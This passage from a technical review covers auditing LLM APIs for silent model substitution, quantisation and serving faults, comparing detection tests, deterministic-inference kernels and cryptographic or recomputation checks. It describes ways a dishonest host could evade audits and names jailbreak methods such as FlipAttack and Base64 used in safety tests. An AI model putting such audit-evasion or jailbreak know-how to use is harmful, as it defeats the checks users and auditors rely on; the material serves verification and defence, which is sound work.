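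All of Together's endpoints passed, although the company had disclosed using quantisation. (The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together.) The quantisation may have been too mild to detect, or Together may have used it on other models.

### One answer per prompt

A provider could notice a tester asking the same question ten times. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) avoid this by asking each question only once and taking their prompts from real conversations. Their method requires a local copy of the authentic model, so it works only for open models.

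For each prompt, the tester collects one answer from the API and 100 from the local copy, then uses the local copy to score how unlikely each answer's tokens are. At each position, the local copy ranks all possible tokens from most to least probable. The score is the average natural logarithm of the ranks of the answer's tokens. For example, an answer of three tokens with ranks 1, 1 and 3 scores (0 + 0 + 1.10)/3 ≈ 0.37.

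The tester then finds where the API's answer falls among the 100 local ones. If it scores higher than 75 of them, its position is 0.75. Over many prompts, an authentic API's positions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the API serves a damaged copy that picks unlikely tokens more often, too many positions will be close to 1. The standard Cramér–von Mises test checks whether the positions are spread evenly.

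Zhu and colleagues compared this rank test with the MMD test, giving each test 100 API answers. They varied the share of answers from a substitute model between 0% and 100% and averaged each test's power (its probability of detecting the substitute) over that range. An average of 1 would mean that the test always detected the substitute, while an average near 0.05 means that it did no better than chance, because both tests have a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%.

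| Substitute | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4 bits | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral-7B, 4 bits | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 4 bits | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8 bits | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B, 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Original weights with a hidden jailbreak prompt | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.82 |

The rank test is better at detecting 4-bit copies and hidden prompts, but neither test reliably detects 8-bit copies. The rank test also needs far more local computing, because it has to generate 100 answers to each of 100 prompts, or 10,000 in total. The choice of prompts affects the results here too. On programming tasks, the rank test's result for 4-bit Gemma fell from 0.39 to 0.14.

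As a control, Zhu and colleagues ran the same weights on two types of Nvidia GPU, the A6000 and the A100. The rank test rejected 6% to 9% of the time and the MMD test 8% to 14%, compared with the 5% expected if the output distributions were the same. The hardware or imperfect calibration of the tests could explain the excess. Either way, testers should run this comparison on their own reference model before accusing a host of changing the model.

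A formatting difference caused a much worse false alarm. The MMD test rejected Hugging Face's Mistral endpoint every time because the API left out the space at the start of each answer, which moved every later character by one position. After the researchers restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%. The rank test had rejected the endpoint only 19% of the time before this fix.

### Light quantisation and partial substitution

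Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested several methods for detecting model substitution by providers that might try to hide it. The methods did poorly at detecting light quantisation.

- They trained text classifiers to tell original models from their 8-bit copies, including FP8 ones. Accuracy was between 49% and 52%, no better than guessing. Similar classifiers had been right about 98% of the time when the texts came from different models.
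- Asking a model what it is revealed at most its family and developer, and a system prompt could usually make it claim to be another model.
- Benchmark scores barely changed. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on a broad knowledge test, and its FP8 copy scored 77.8%.
- Greedy answers from the APIs never matched a local copy's exactly, so comparing texts word for word would accuse every provider.

The MMD test had less than 20% power to detect 8-bit copies of three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Gao and colleagues report a much higher median power, but their median also covers larger models and other kinds of change. Zhu and colleagues also had little success detecting 8-bit copies, so testers should not rely on text alone to detect them.

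Mixing makes detection harder still. When an 8-bit copy supplied 20% of the answers from a 70-billion-weight model, the MMD test did no better than chance. A similar share of a less safe substitute could matter a great deal. Suppose the original complies with 2% of harmful requests and the substitute with 30%. If the substitute answered a fifth of the requests, the overall rate would be

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30% = 7.6%

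A substitute that different would probably be easier to detect than an 8-bit copy, but a tester might still miss it after seeing only a few answers.

Two studies from 2026 look at this problem. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates how many requests a tester needs before at least one answer gives the substitute away:

number of requests = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

where δ is the accepted chance of missing it, ε is the share of requests that go to the substitute, and q is the chance that one of its answers is recognisable. For a 4-bit copy of a very small Qwen model, q was 0.42 on a prompt with highly varied answers. If the copy handles 10% of the traffic, this comes to about 72 requests. On a prompt with more predictable answers, q was only 0.06, close to the false-positive rate of about 5%, so the tester could not detect the copy. Even the figure of 72 is optimistic if 5% of the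 original's own answers look suspicious, because 72 authentic answers would then include three or four false signals.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *API-TAIL* that honest hosts serve one model in many legitimate ways, so the null hypothesis of a substitution test has to cover all of them. On real hosts of two model families, their test met its false-alarm criterion on all 26 honest endpoints. When 10% of requests went to a substituted model, the test detected it after a few hundred requests, which cost cents.

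A provider could also recognise a test and treat it differently, for example by sending well-known benchmark questions to the authentic model and everything else to a cheaper one. Cai and colleagues point out that this defeats any method based on fixed, public prompts. Tests are harder to recognise if they use new prompts that resemble ordinary traffic, but Zhu and colleagues have not tested their method against a provider that knows how it works. Stronger assurance requires proof from the provider, which few providers offer.

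### Resellers

Outsiders cannot run closed models such as GPT-5 themselves, but those who buy access from a reseller can compare the reseller's model with the developer's official API.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied resellers that sell access to AI models without documenting where it comes from, often to people in countries the developers do not serve. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers. Between September and December 2025, they tested eight models in depth at each of three popular services, so their results on behaviour cover 24 endpoints, not all 17 services.

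The program LLMmap identifies a model by sending it a fixed set of questions and finding the closest match in a database of known models. In a test of 24 endpoints, the closest match for 11 (46%) was not the model being sold.

| Model on sale | Closest match | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | 2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 1 |
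| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | 1 |

Some of these matches look like fraud, such as selling a small open model as GPT-4o-mini, but others do not. A reseller would lose money by supplying GPT-4o to customers who paid for GPT-4o-mini, so LLMmap may have misidentified a related model. The GPT-5 matches are also doubtful. The two endpoints scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on the AIME 2025 maths competition, while Qwen2.5-7B, a model about the size of GLM-4-9B, scored 3.3%. LLMmap always returns the nearest model in its database, and in these two cases that model was a poor match. The resellers may have mixed several models or used one that was not in the database.

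In a check with known models, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of endpoints serving the advertised model and missed 5% of substitutions. The MMD test wrongly flagged 4.7% and missed 18.7%. The check included only three kinds of substitution, so the error rates may be higher for the resellers' endpoints.

Identifying a model correctly did not guarantee that it behaved normally. LLMmap correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, but the model scored about 37% there on a set of medical exam questions, compared with 83.8% through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced or switched off the model's reasoning to save money.

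The safety test used harmful requests disguised by four jailbreak methods, and a language model scored how harmful the answers were from 0 to 1. The scores differed in both directions.

| Model and jailbreak, on JailbreakBench's 100 requests | Official API | Resellers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, FlipAttack | 0.90 | 0.67 to 0.68 |
| GPT-5-mini, Base64 | 0.02 | 0.04 at one reseller |

The GPT-5-mini score doubled, but the increase amounts to only about two fully harmful answers per 100 requests. The fall for Gemini is much larger, though the resellers' version may not have been better at refusing. FlipAttack reverses the characters of a request, so the model has to decode it before it can help. A model with less reasoning might fail to decode it, which would also fit the poor medical scores of the resellers' version.

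A researcher who tested Gemini through one of these resellers would have underestimated how easily the official model could be jailbroken. Researchers can also overestimate this when a reseller's endpoint gives more harmful answers than the official model would.

Results from the same endpoints also show why testers should include harmful prompts. The MMD test found no difference between the official Gemini 2.5 Flash and any of the three resellers' versions on mathematics questions, but it found a difference for all three on both sets of harmful requests.

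Later audits use prompts chosen to distinguish particular models. *KBF* (2026) looks for questions that the official model answers consistently and, where useful, that a cheaper model answers differently. It detected all 155 substitutions in its tests and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons between identical models, though with so few comparisons the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17%. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes that, after a mismatch, the tester compare the answers with those of likely substitutes and estimate how many requests each one handled.

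### Comparing an API with its own past

Outsiders testing a closed model through its official API can compare its answers only with answers they saved earlier. This can reveal a change since then, but it cannot show that the model matched the developer's evaluation at that time. A published refusal rate is not enough to check this match, because the rate depends on the prompts and judge the developer used.

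Some APIs return *log-probabilities*, the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These contain much more information than a single sampled token. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the prompt "x", ask for one token, and record the log-probabilities. They vary slightly from request to request, so the tester averages several requests from each period and computes

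S = (1/n) Σ_i |a_i − b_i|

where a_i and b_i are the average log-probabilities of token i before and after, and n is the number of tokens. If one token's average goes from −0.50 to −0.60 and another's from −1.20 to −1.00, S is (0.10 + 0.20)/2 = 0.15. A permutation test shows whether that is more than the usual variation.

Chauvin and colleagues compared the method with the MMD test on 290 altered versions of five small models. The table shows how well each method separated altered models from originals, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It also shows the cost of hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices.

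| Method | Score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| MMD test | 0.67 | $146 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |

The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. It was tested on versions altered by fine-tuning, deleting weights or adding random noise, but not by quantisation, so the results don't show directly how well it detects a 4-bit copy.

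Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 likely changes. Thirty-four affected open-weight models, and none affected the 19 OpenAI endpoints. They counted only large shifts, so they may have missed smaller changes. Nobody confirmed any of the 37. Nebius replied that it makes changes regularly but would not discuss particular ones, and Lambda also declined to give details. At least one change was probably superficial, because the text of the tokens had changed but their probabilities had not, which suggests a change to the tokeniser.

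The method cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware or software, and it requires log-probabilities, which many APIs do not return. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter returned them. Cai and colleagues list Anthropic among the providers that did not return them in March 2025, so this method could not have detected that year's faults in Claude. Even if log-probabilities had been available, while the routing fault affected 0.8% of requests, a single hourly request would have been misrouted only about once every five days.

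In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) describe a newer method that needs only text. To find prompts on which the model's top two tokens are almost tied, they send many random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that produce more than one first token. A tiny change to the model can break such a tie and noticeably change the mix of tokens. For most of the commercial APIs they tested, they found suitable prompts in fewer than 1,500 requests. Monitoring then cost about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods.

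The same sensitivity could cause false alarms, because a change in server traffic might alter the mix of returned tokens while the weights stay the same. A server with batch-invariant kernels and uniform hardware would always return the same token for a given prompt, so the search would find no suitable prompts. The method also needs a temperature setting, which some of the newest models no longer offer.

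Neither method measures refusals, but both can help a user decide when to test them. Running a 1,000-prompt refusal test every hour would take almost 9 million requests a year. Chauvin and colleagues' log-probability monitoring detected an average of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, so a user who repeated the test only after an alarm would run it about once a year. Testing only after an alarm would miss a change to a separate safety classifier, because the model's response to "x" would stay the same. The user also needs to repeat the refusal test on a fixed schedule, such as once a month.

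## Making the served model match the evaluated one

Outsiders can only detect that a served model has changed, but the operator can remove some of the differences between the evaluation and serving set-ups, starting with rounding that depends on other users' traffic. The operator can also give outsiders evidence of what it ran.

### Adding in the same order for every batch

A batch-invariant kernel adds up the numbers for each token in the same order, no matter how many requests share the machine. Thinking Machines explains that on a single GPU only three of a model's operations need special kernels, because the others handle each number separately and add nothing up.

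The simplest of the three is *RMSNorm*, which keeps the values passing between layers at a steady size. For a token with d values, it turns each value x_i into

x_i × w_i / √((x_1² + … + x_d²) / d)

where w_i is a weight from training. Only the sum of squares depends on the order of addition. An ordinary kernel gives each token to one core, but if there are fewer tokens than cores, it may split a token's sum between several of them. A batch-invariant kernel never splits the sum. This leaves some cores idle when traffic is light, but the step is short then anyway.

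For matrix multiplication, the engineers use one block size and one tensor-core instruction for every batch. Thinking Machines' version is about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library, and the slowdown is largest on very small batches.

Attention is harder because its sums run over all the earlier tokens, and the server may have processed those in several pieces. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, with 80 tokens in the KV cache and 48 new ones. If it handles the cached and new tokens separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. Handling all 128 together takes only four blocks, so the kernel groups the additions differently. The server can avoid this difference by writing the new keys and values into the cache first and then reading everything from there.

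Attention also has to split its sums to be fast, since each request adds only one token at a time but may have thousands of earlier ones. Ordinary kernels set the number of parts according to the GPU's workload. They might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four parts of 250 when traffic is light and two parts of 500 when it is heavy. A batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of the parts. With a size of 256, the 1,000 tokens always form three parts of 256 and one of 232.

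The server must also cut long prompts at fixed points. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, a September 2025 LMSYS post about the open-source serving engine SGLang, gives an example with two 6,000-token prompts and a cap of 8,192 tokens per step. Normally the server would process the first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second, so the cut in the second prompt would depend on the length of the first. SGLang's deterministic mode cuts the second prompt at 2,048 tokens, the fixed size it uses to divide prompts.

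### What batch invariance costs

These kernels made all 1,000 Feynman answers identical, but they are slower. In a separate test by Thinking Machines, Qwen3-8B generated 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each on one GPU. This took 26 seconds with ordinary vLLM, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved attention kernel.

SGLang reduced the cost further. The table shows how much longer LMSYS's test workloads took in deterministic mode with three attention libraries.

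| Attention library | 1,024 tokens in, 1,024 out | 4,096 in, 4,096 out | 8,192 in, 8,192 out |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashInfer | +43% | +46% | +24% |
| FlashAttention 3 | +27% | +30% | +36% |
| Triton | +55% | +45% | +45% |

LMSYS also checked deterministic mode by running prompts 50 times in varying batches. Every test produced only one distinct output, whereas one test in normal mode produced 18.

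*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) independently measured SGLang's deterministic mode on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When all the requests were available from the start, the server produced 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second in this mode. Users of a busy live service would notice a bigger difference, because requests queue up when the server is slower. At 18 requests per second, the median time to complete a request rose from 2.8 to 10.6 seconds.

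Deterministic mode also applies to the whole batch, so it slows every request even if only one user needs a repeatable answer. With eleven requests running, the server produced 931 tokens per second in normal mode and 415 in deterministic mode.

In September 2025, SGLang's mode supported only conventional models, on one or two GPUs. vLLM's mode, still in beta, now covers much more. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists Nvidia GPUs from the A100 generation onwards, AMD Instinct GPUs and Intel GPUs. The tested models range from one with 0.3 billion weights to DeepSeek-V3, and include mixture-of-experts models such as gpt-oss-120b. When several GPUs share a model, vLLM adds their partial results in a fixed order.

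Even two different programs can be made to agree exactly. In vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, engineers matched vLLM bit for bit with the training program TorchTitan on Qwen3 1.7B. They checked every kernel call and made both programs use equivalent operations. A developer could match its evaluation and production software in the same way, but a small change to either program's copy of the model code can break the match. The matching also made the training run take 2.4 times as long.

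### Storing weights in 16 bits and computing in 32

An operator who doesn't fix the order of addition can make the rounding errors so small that the order rarely matters. Running the whole model in FP32 does this, but according to Yuan and colleagues it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16.

Their alternative, *LayerCast*, stores the weights in BF16 and converts each weight matrix to FP32 just before multiplying with it. Only one matrix at a time takes up the extra space, so LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32. It still does the arithmetic in FP32, so it mainly saves memory rather than time.

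Yuan and colleagues tested LayerCast with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the 500 maths problems, varying the batch size and the type and number of GPUs. Fewer than 3.4% of the answers diverged, compared with almost all in BF16. Unlike batch-invariant kernels, LayerCast therefore also reduces the differences caused by changing GPUs, but it does not eliminate them.

LayerCast helps an evaluation carry over only if the provider also serves the model with it. If a developer evaluates a model with LayerCast and then serves it in ordinary BF16, the published score will be easy to reproduce but will come from a different set-up from the one users get.

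### Checking fast answers with a repeatable pass

Gond and colleagues avoid both special kernels and FP32. Their system, LLM-42, relies on most ordinary kernels adding numbers in the same order whenever the batch has the same shape. The server generates tokens quickly in batches of varying shape, and LLM-42 then checks them in a pass with a fixed shape.

Suppose the server has confirmed one token and then writes three more at full speed. The checking pass reads all four together and computes which token should follow each of them. If its choices match the three new tokens, the server keeps them and adds a fourth that the check produced. If the second new token doesn't match, the server keeps the first, replaces the second with the check's choice, and discards the third. The server shows the user only confirmed tokens, and it overwrites the KV cache with values from the check, since small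 differences in the cache could affect later tokens.

LLM-42's method resembles speculative decoding, but the same model generates and checks the tokens, so most of them pass. In one test, more than half of the requests needed no corrections. Checking longer stretches of tokens makes each check more efficient but wastes more work when a token fails. Under live traffic, the server recomputed about 7% of tokens with 32-token stretches and 46% with 256-token stretches. LLM-42 therefore checks short stretches from several requests together.

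Only requests for repeatable answers go through the check. In the test where one of the eleven requests needed a repeatable answer, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, 2% fewer than normal mode. When every request needed one, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads and 6% slower on the other.

The prototype has drawbacks that these figures do not reflect. It cannot reuse cached prompt openings between requests, so a service whose requests mostly share long openings would have to repeat a lot of computation. It also does not yet work with speculative decoding. Gond and colleagues measured its speed on only one model, although they checked its correctness on three others.

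Choosing repeatability request by request can also introduce a new difference between the tested set-up and the one users get. If a developer switches it on for safety tests but leaves it off for users, users get unchecked answers, which the tests did not measure. Both kinds of answer come from the same weights, so the difference should be no larger than other rounding effects, but the developer would need to measure it.

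### What repeatable answers leave open

Batch-invariant kernels do not guarantee the same results on different hardware. Thinking Machines notes that results may differ between types of GPU or software versions, even though each one repeats its own results exactly. If a provider uses two types of GPU, a user could therefore get different answers to the same prompt, depending on where the router sends it. The number of GPUs can also affect results, although Gond and colleagues cite separate work on kernels that remove this effect.

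In vLLM's batch-invariant mode, a model gives the same answer every time, but a quantised copy can still answer differently from the original. This applies to Qwen3-4B and its 4-bit AWQ copy, which are both on vLLM's list of tested models.

Repeatable answers can still be wrong. A server with the chat-template fault that stopped most of Kimi K2's tool calls would make the same mistake on every run. Kadadekar's tests showed that batch-invariant mode removes refusal flips but does not make the remaining answers safe.

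### The argument against deterministic inference

Joshi and colleagues want providers to keep the distribution and meaning of answers stable rather than the exact text. They object that a single greedy answer misses rare harmful answers, but that is not their only objection.

They argue that a test with one deterministic answer per prompt also misses failures that appear when the tester rewords a prompt and abilities that a model shows only some of the time. Determinism undermines methods that sample several solutions and compare them, and a jailbreak that works once on a deterministic system will work every time.

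Most of this is an argument against using greedy decoding with one answer per prompt, and a deterministic server does not require that. Joshi and colleagues themselves separate intentional sampling from the uncontrolled effects of batching and rounding, and an operator can remove those effects while still sampling.

LMSYS describes how SGLang does this. The server uses a seed to compute a random number g_i for each token i, and chooses the token with the highest value of

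z_i + T × g_i

where z_i is the token's logit and T is the temperature. If the numbers come from a *Gumbel distribution*, this selects each token with exactly the probability p_i given earlier. A tester can use seeds 1 to 100 to collect 100 varied answers, and get the same 100 the next day. If a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt 2% of the time, a greedy test will probably never show it, but 100 seeded answers have an 87% chance of including at least one.

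Seeds also make it easier to tell whether an update changed a model's behaviour. In the earlier example of a model that refuses 10% of prompts half the time, two independent runs disagree on 5% of prompts even though nothing has changed. With the same seeds and batch-invariant kernels, two runs of the same set-up never disagree, so any flip after an update must come from the update.

The point about jailbreaks is correct but not very important. If a jailbreak works 5% of the time on a server that samples, an attacker who tries it 60 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, so randomness mostly just delays the attack. Repeatability also helps the defender, who can reproduce the failure and confirm a repair.

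Joshi and colleagues' argument is stronger on priorities. In Yuan and colleagues' sampled tests, changing the configuration had little effect on average scores, so a provider that wants a more accurate refusal rate would usually gain more from collecting extra answers than from using deterministic kernels that slow its servers by a third. Those kernels are more useful for finding faults and for letting someone else check what the provider ran.

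### Repairing a quantised build

If quantisation has changed a model's refusals, the operator has three main options. It can quantise the model again with a method designed to preserve refusals, such as the one proposed in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*. It can use more bits for the parts whose quantisation causes the damage, as Xu and colleagues did with Qwen-2.5-7B's KV cache. Or it can train the quantised model further on examples of correct refusals and harmless requests.

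A repaired build may recover the original refusal rate but refuse different prompts. It may also have regained its refusals by becoming more cautious in general, as 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B did with harmless requests written in a jailbreak style. The operator therefore needs to compare the two builds' responses to each prompt, using harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

Further training carries an additional risk because it changes weights that also affect other behaviour. The result is a new build, so the operator would have to repeat any other safety tests it relies on, including tests for knowledge the developer had tried to remove.

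### Recomputing an answer to check it

A provider can also help others verify which model produced an answer. The verifier needs a trusted copy of the weights. It runs the prompt and the finished answer through the model in one pass, much as in prefill, and compares the results with what the provider returned. This is faster than generating the answer because the model processes all the tokens in parallel.

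If the verifier and provider use the same hardware, software and batch-invariant kernels, their results should match exactly. Otherwise, the verifier must allow for rounding. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) does this with a fingerprint of the model's internal values. For every 32 tokens, the provider encodes the 128 largest values from the last layer in 258 bytes, compared with the 262 kilobytes needed to store all the last-layer values for Llama-3.1-8B. Large values make good fingerprints because rounding changes them relatively little.

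The verifier recomputes the values and compares their exponents and mantissas separately. For BF16, it rejects an answer if more than 38 exponents differ, or if the mantissa differences have a mean above 10 units or a median above 8. In tests by Ong and colleagues on three models of 8 to 10 billion weights, these limits accepted every honest answer from different GPUs and attention kernels and caught every change of model, prompt or precision. But the researchers chose the limits after analysing the errors in these experiments, so other hardware or subtler changes could lead to false alarms and misses.

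*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes the method in use. The project trained a reasoning model with answers generated on computers it did not control. Validators checked the fingerprints up to 100 times faster than the computers had written the answers, and could save more time by checking only a random sample. Even if validators check only 5% of batches, someone who cheats on 100 batches has a 0.6% chance of avoiding every check.

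However, a fingerprint shows only that the right model processed the text, not that it wrote it. A provider could let a cheap model write the answer, run the right model over it once and send a valid fingerprint. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges this but argues that computing the fingerprint would cost the provider as much as it had hoped to save. That seems too strong, because the paper also says that reading a finished text often has three to five times the throughput of writing one.

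### Checking the choice of tokens

Karvonen and colleagues close the loophole with a second method, *Token-DiFR*, which checks the tokens themselves. The provider and the verifier use the same seed, so they add the same random numbers to the logits. For each token t in the answer, the verifier computes

score = max_i (z_i + T × g_i) − (z_t + T × g_t)

The score is zero if the verifier would have chosen the same token. Suppose that at T = 1 the verifier's totals are 1.3 for "First" and 1.2 for "I". If the provider returned "I", the score is 0.1, which rounding could explain. If the total for "First" were −0.5 instead and the provider returned "First", the score would be 1.7, which is much harder to explain. With an honest provider, more than 98% of tokens match exactly.

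The verifier averages the scores over a batch of many tokens and flags the batch if the average is above a threshold. The table shows how well this worked for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested, with honest runs on several GPU set-ups as the baseline. The values cover only thresholds that wrongly flag at most 1% of honest batches, and they are scaled so that 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

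| Change by the provider | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.79 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FP8 KV cache | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A few short answers can reveal 4-bit weights, but detecting an FP8 cache takes thousands of tokens. A single 30-token refusal is too short to verify by itself, since the value for 4-bit weights at that length was only 0.61.

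Karvonen and colleagues also simulated a sampling fault that ignored the logits for 1% of tokens and picked one of the top two at random. Averaging the scores missed the fault on Qwen3-30B-A3B, because the few bad tokens barely changed an average taken over thousands of good ones. Using only the largest scores detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens. A provider looking for faults like those in Claude's sampling code should therefore monitor both the average and the largest scores.

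Karvonen and colleagues offer *Activation-DiFR*, a quicker check of the model's calculations that, like TOPLOC, sends compressed internal values. It needed about 4 tokens to detect 4-bit weights and 16 to detect an FP8 cache, but it has the same loophole as TOPLOC.

### How rounding limits these checks

Legitimate differences in hardware make all these methods less sensitive. When the provider and the verifier both ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on H200 GPUs, Token-DiFR could detect the temperature change within a few thousand tokens, but with mixed GPU set-ups it could not detect the change at all. Activation-DiFR needed 0.28 bytes of fingerprint per token to detect an FP8 cache almost perfectly on matching GPUs, but 7.25 bytes when the provider used A100s and the verifier an H200.

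The 1% false-alarm rate also applies only to set-ups that the verifier has accepted as honest. Running Qwen3-30B-A3B unquantised in Hugging Face's software produced differences about as large as those from using an FP8 cache in vLLM, so Karvonen and colleagues left those runs out of the baseline. An honest provider using Hugging Face's software could therefore trigger an alarm, but including those runs in the baseline would make a quantised cache harder to detect.

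They suggest a simpler way to set the threshold, which is to run the model with an FP8 cache and tolerate any difference up to the size this produces. This would be a poor choice for a guarantee about refusals, because the verifier could approve a served set-up that had lost almost a third of its refusals, as Qwen-2.5-7B did with one FP8 cache format.

Users can already apply Token-DiFR to open models at temperature 0, where no seed is needed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues checked five hosts of Llama-3.1-8B with 2,000 prompts each. Groq's answers were close to the BF16 reference, and SiliconFlow's resembled those of an FP8 build, as advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template, which probably explains much of their difference. A dishonest host could pass this test by serving the right model only at temperature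 0. Checking ordinary traffic requires the host to accept seeds and disclose how it samples.

These methods require the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use them on closed models. The developer can use them to monitor its own servers, and could give an auditor access to a trusted copy of the model.

### Proof without sharing the weights

In principle, a provider could prove its calculations correct with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces a verifier without revealing private inputs such as the model's weights. But current methods are far too slow for chat. Ong and colleagues estimate that for a 13-billion-weight model, one such system would need about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer and 18 days to verify it.

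*Hardware attestation* is much faster. The processor computes a *hash* of the software it loads, a short code that changes if even one bit of the software changes. It then signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. If that software also checks the hash of the weights, a caller can confirm that the machine loaded a particular build without seeing the build. Unlike the recomputation methods, attestation needs no tolerance for rounding, because it checks the files rather than the results.

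The caller must trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that the operator, who has physical access to the machine, cannot extract the key. The attestation must also cover everything that can change an answer, including the chat template, the sampling code and any separate safety classifier. Because it identifies the running software without showing that it works correctly, a server with Anthropic's compiler fault could have passed. For a tested refusal rate to apply to the served model, the developer would have to publish the hashes of the set-up it tested, and the caller would have to check that the server's hashes match.
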